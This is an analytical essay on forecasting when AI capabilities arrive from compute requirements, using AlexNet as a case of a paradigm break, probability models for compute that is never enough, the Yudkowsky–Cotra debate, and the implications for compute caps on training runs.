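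If affordable compute doubles every two years and better algorithms halve the requirement every two years, the gap shrinks by a factor of two each year and closes between 2025 and 2040. If a laboratory were willing to spend 1,000 times as much as Xerox straight away, the gap would close between about 2015 and 2030.

AlexNet reached 83.0% in 2012. It used 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 500 times less than the lowest estimate and 10 million times less than the highest.

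This forecast could have given the wrong date even if it was right about hand-designed features. A forecaster who suspected that the old method's accuracy would plateau might have understood the method better but predicted an even later date, or "never".

Compute extrapolation would also have done badly within a single paradigm. The deep Fisher network of 2013, which still relied mostly on hand-designed features, reached 79.2% accuracy. By the same method, that should have taken at least 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the network used at most 5 × 10¹⁷. The improvement came largely from adding a second layer, which extrapolating from training passes could not have predicted.

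Extending the trend in accuracy would have worked better. The best result improved by 2.5 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and at that pace accuracy would have reached 83% around 2015. That trend already included the effect of new ideas, although extrapolating from two data points is unreliable.

The AlexNet example is biased because its target is AlexNet's own accuracy, chosen with the knowledge that a break occurred. It shows how large the error can be, but not how often such errors happen. A forecast can also err in the other direction, when the predicted compute arrives and the capability does not. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, recalls that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected supercomputers to reach 10 trillion operations per second, his estimate for the human brain, by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but the human-level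 AI that Moravec expected at about the same time did not arrive.

### Putting a probability on infinity

A forecaster who isn't sure that current methods can work at all can give an infinite requirement its own probability, p. Suppose p is 30%. If the requirement is finite, suppose its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a median of 10³⁰ FLOP and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. The chance that C FLOP would be enough is then

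P(C) = (1 − p) × Φ((log₁₀ C − 30)/3),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies less than z standard deviations above its centre.

The overall median is the amount of compute at which P(C) reaches 50%. With p at 30%, Φ must equal 0.5/0.7, or 0.714, which it does 0.566 standard deviations above the centre. The median is therefore 10^(30 + 3 × 0.566), or about 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. This is 50 times the 10³⁰ FLOP it would be without the 30% chance that the requirement is infinite.

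| Chance that no amount is enough | Compute with a 10% chance of being enough | Compute with a 50% chance of being enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 10³⁰ |
| 4% | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10³⁰ |
| 10% | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10³⁰ |
| 30% | 6 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10³¹ |
| 45% | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 10³⁴ |
| 50% | 3 × 10²⁷ | no finite amount |

In this example, changing p from Cotra's 10% to Davidson's 4% changes the median by less than a factor of two. Near 50%, the median becomes extremely sensitive to p, and at 50% there is no finite median, because P(C) approaches 50% without reaching it. The low end of the distribution moves much less, so uncertainty about p matters less for judging whether AI might arrive soon than for estimating the median.

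The mean of log₁₀ C becomes infinite at a smaller p than the median does. If there is any chance p above zero that current methods can't work with any amount of compute, even one in a million, the mean is infinite. A forecaster who reports a mean of 30 has left out the infinite cases, so the figure applies only if current methods can work.

Failed training runs should also raise p, the chance that no amount of compute is enough. If a run of 10³⁰ FLOP fails, that rules out half of the finite cases and none of the infinite ones, so p rises from 30% to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or 46%. If a run of 10³³ FLOP fails too, p rises to 73%. Further failures would bring p closer to 100% without reaching it.

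A forecast can also level off for other reasons. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* notes that under Cotra's evolution hypothesis, the chance of transformative AI stays at about 50% in 2100 and beyond. The essay attributes this mostly to her limits on improvements in algorithms and hardware prices. The compute requirement is finite, but in about half of the cases nobody can afford it.

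Some forecasters apply a much larger discount than Cotra does. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her report with the results of a forecasting tournament. Her model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when it uses the skilled forecasters' estimates of spending, hardware and algorithmic progress. The same forecasters gave a median of 3.75% when asked directly. If doubts about whether compute is enough explained the whole difference, the forecasters would be assigning a probability of nearly 90% to compute not being enough. They may have had other reasons for their lower forecast, such as expecting regulation or a slow economic response, so this figure is an upper limit.

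### More than one paradigm

A probability of infinity describes current methods, whereas people usually want to know when an ability will arrive by any method. For that, a forecaster needs a list of paradigms. Let T_i be the date when researchers get paradigm i to work, and let S_i be the date when they can afford the compute that it needs. The ability arrives at the earliest date on which some paradigm meets both conditions:

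arrival = min over i of max(T_i, S_i).

If a paradigm's requirement is infinite, its S_i is infinite and doesn't affect the minimum, as long as another paradigm has a finite S_i. In 2011, for example, S may have been infinite for hand-designed features at 83% accuracy, but the minimum was 2012 because deep networks reached that accuracy then.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the current paradigm has the distribution above, with a 30% chance that no amount of compute is enough. A new paradigm has a 5% chance of appearing each year. The new paradigm has a 20% chance of never being enough and otherwise a median requirement of 10²⁸ FLOP, with the same spread. The largest affordable training run is 10²⁷ FLOP today and grows tenfold every five years. If the two paradigms' prospects are independent, the chances that at least one is enough are as follows.

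| Years from now | Affordable compute | Current paradigm | New paradigm | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 11% | 0% | 11% |
| 10 | 10²⁹ | 26% | 20% | 41% |
| 20 | 10³¹ | 44% | 43% | 68% |
| 30 | 10³³ | 59% | 60% | 83% |

The median date is about 23 years away with the current paradigm alone and about 13 years away with both. If there were a 60% chance that current methods would never suffice, the median compute requirement for those methods would be infinite, but the median date with both paradigms would still be about 17 years away. A forecaster can therefore think that current methods will probably never work and still expect the ability fairly soon.

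It is optimistic to assume that the paradigms succeed or fail independently, because whatever makes one fail may also make the next one fail. Under that assumption, the chance in the example that at least one eventually works is 94%. If the new paradigm failed only when the current one also failed, the chance would be 80%.

The harder problem is that nobody knows what numbers to use for a paradigm that doesn't exist yet. A forecaster in 2011 could at least have listed neural networks and guessed at their chances, since researchers were already training deep ones in 2006. For a method nobody has thought of, a forecaster has to make up both the 5% chance and the 10²⁸ compute requirement.

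### Requirements for methods nobody has found

Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues that forecasts like Cotra's fail because the first human-level AI will use compute in a way that today's researchers don't know about. He concludes that an estimate based on today's methods is little help in predicting how much compute that AI will need. In his view, the arrival date depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge, and forecasters can graph only the first of these.

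In his essay, Yudkowsky applies Cotra's efficiency trend to the past and finds the results implausible. If algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every two to three years, researchers with pre-Transformer methods should have been able to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, using about twice its compute. Researchers with 2006 methods should likewise have been able to reach professional-level Go using 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute.

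Later work gives some support to the language-model example. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a gain of about 77-fold for the Transformer over the LSTM at 2017 compute, far more than twofold. But a finite gain shows only that the trend was too slow, and is not evidence of a plateau.

Yudkowsky argues that older methods plateau. He writes that support vector machines, a family of classifiers popular before deep learning, could never have led to human-level AI because more and more compute did not produce "arbitrarily better answers". He also mentions a winning 2007 entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, which combined 107 models because there was no standard way to turn the same effort into one much better model. His description fits the older paradigm of 2012 well, since many of the classifiers used on top of hand-designed image features were support vector machines.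 However, he is recalling how the field worked and gives no scaling curves.

In 2021 he suspected that the GPT design had a plateau too. He wrote that it would probably level off not far beyond GPT-3 if it were scaled up to Cotra's brain-sized network. In his retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander judges that events have mostly supported Cotra's assumptions over those of her challengers, and he credits her with getting the importance of scaling right. Language models have gone far beyond GPT-3, but developers also changed how they train them, so nobody knows where the original method would have levelled off.

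Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2021 that twelve more orders of magnitude of compute would probably be enough for transformative AI with the ideas of the time. Because it names an amount, this claim is stronger than saying that some amount would be enough. AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft, used about 10²³ FLOP, and twelve orders of magnitude more is 10³⁵. According to Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, that is also Cotra's median requirement, so her estimates give about a 50% chance that it would be enough.

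The claim also turns the disagreement with Yudkowsky into a question about existing methods, which researchers can partly test. A plateau before 10³⁵ becomes less likely with each larger run that brings new abilities, and more likely with each that brings none despite being well tuned. Even a confident answer would not give a date, since a new paradigm could need far less compute.

### Bounds and averages

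Holden Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends Cotra's method while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. He uses her estimates to set limits on when transformative AI might arrive. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* adds that most of Yudkowsky's critique targets assumptions that her report explicitly does not make about how developers will build transformative AI. If transformative AI would require 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods, a better method can only lower that requirement, so the date when 10³⁵ FLOP becomes affordable is an upper bound on the arrival date.

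Yudkowsky anticipates this defence in his dialogue and answers that an upper bound exists only if the described method would work at all, which he doubts. An imagined opponent then objects that if current methods might fail, Cotra's dates could be too early, so Yudkowsky can't also say that they are predictably too late. Yudkowsky admits that the objection is partly fair and separates his two claims.

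The list of paradigms shows that the claims are compatible. Current methods may require infinite compute, which removes the upper bound, and a method that needs less compute may still arrive early enough to make the median date too late. This happened in 2012 if hand-designed features had a ceiling below AlexNet's accuracy.

Evolution provides a more secure bound than a scaled-up network, because it did produce human intelligence. If simulated evolution counts as a current method, some finite amount of compute should be enough. But Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP covers only nervous system activity. She assumes that researchers would have suitable training environments, and mentions that simulating the DNA of early animals might take more compute than simulating their nerves. The true bound could therefore be far higher, though still finite. There is no similar proof that hand-designed image features can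 succeed, since human vision shows that recognition is possible but not that Fisher vectors can achieve it.

Another defence is that the trend already includes breaks. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* illustrates this argument with Go. Exhaustive search would work in principle, so every invention in Go programs only does something already possible more efficiently, and an efficiency trend covers it. Alexander mocks the argument by imagining a Victorian who says anyone could reach space by standing a ship on its end and climbing it, so a spacecraft is merely a more efficient ship.

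Averaging paradigm changes into a smooth trend works if each change cuts the compute requirement by a finite factor and the trend covers enough of them. Suppose ordinary progress halves the requirement every 2.5 years, and a new paradigm cuts it 10,000-fold once every 20 years. The total gain over 20 years is about 2.6 million, the same as halving every 11 months. A forecaster using the smooth trend would be right at the end of the 20 years, but just before the paradigm change would underestimate the requirement by a factor of up to 10,000. If the old method could never have reached the target, the gain from the new paradigm has no finite size and can't be averaged into a trend.

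The data behind a forecast also have to include the breaks between paradigms. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for compute requirements starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the break of 2012. Davidson follows Cotra in assuming even slower progress, with a halving every 2.5 years, and calls the choice conservative.

### Forecasts since 2025

Cotra's median date now looks too late. According to Alexander's retrospective, a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and current estimates range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The ordinary efficiency trend may account for much of this error, so a new paradigm need not explain all of it. Cotra's halving every 2.5 years amounts to 1.3-fold progress a year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2- to 6-fold. At 3-fold a year, algorithms would reduce a compute requirement by a factor of 59,000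 in ten years, compared with 16 at Cotra's rate.

According to the retrospective, the people who still expect much later dates are mostly those who think the current paradigm will fail. In Cotra's model, the chance that no amount of compute is enough was just the remaining 10%, but it has become a central disagreement.

Some newer forecasting models extrapolate time horizons, the lengths of tasks that AI can complete, instead of a compute requirement. They don't require an estimate of how much compute an older method would have used, and changes such as the arrival of reasoning models appear in the data as faster progress. But a forecaster still has to assume the trend will last until horizons are long enough. If current methods level off first, the extrapolated date will be wrong for the same reason an extrapolated compute requirement would be.

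To examine how scale-dependent algorithms affect such extrapolations, Forethought uses the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to compare the gain from 2017 to 2025 with and without growth in compute. With the growth that actually happened, the gain is 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of it comes from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer. A forecaster who applied the 7-month trend to a world with fixed compute would greatly overestimate the gain.

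If different algorithms become useful at different scales, the ones available at 10²⁷ FLOP could be much better or much worse than those found at 10¹⁸. The past rate of progress is then weak evidence about the future rate, which could be higher or lower. Forethought therefore does not conclude that progress at fixed compute must be slow. The same uncertainty applies to a paradigm that works only at scales nobody has tried.

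### Compute caps

The disagreement matters for policy because some proposals would cap the size of training runs. Forethought discusses one such proposal, an international agreement with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so they would also restrict research on algorithms. At that rate, in five years a run at the cap would match a run today that used 243 times as much compute.

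If much of that progress depends on growing compute, a cap would stay effective for longer. If the doubling time at fixed compute were twice as long, for example, compute requirements would fall 1.7-fold a year, and after five years a run at the cap would be worth only about 16 times as much as at the start. Forethought concludes that a cap would be more effective than earlier estimates implied and that the case for restricting research would be weaker.

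Forethought draws the opposite conclusion about plans that let training runs grow while slowing research. One such plan, *AI 2040*, would raise the largest runs from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035. As compute grows, a scale-dependent improvement becomes larger and easier to notice. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would obviously beat an LSTM today, because it would still be perhaps 100 times as efficient as the LSTM, instead of 1,000 times. It would therefore be difficult to keep researchers from finding such improvements.

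Caps on the size of runs still allow a good deal of research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop the techniques behind leading open models. Its estimate for FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of a Transformer, is 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/1,600 of the proposed cap.

Forethought's argument for caps relies on a pattern in language models since 2017, in which the largest gains grew with scale. A new paradigm might not follow that pattern. In 2011, a cap of 10¹⁸ FLOP would have looked generous, at 20 to 200 times what the Xerox system used. Hand-designed features might never have reached 83% accuracy under that cap, but AlexNet reached it with less than half the compute the cap allowed.
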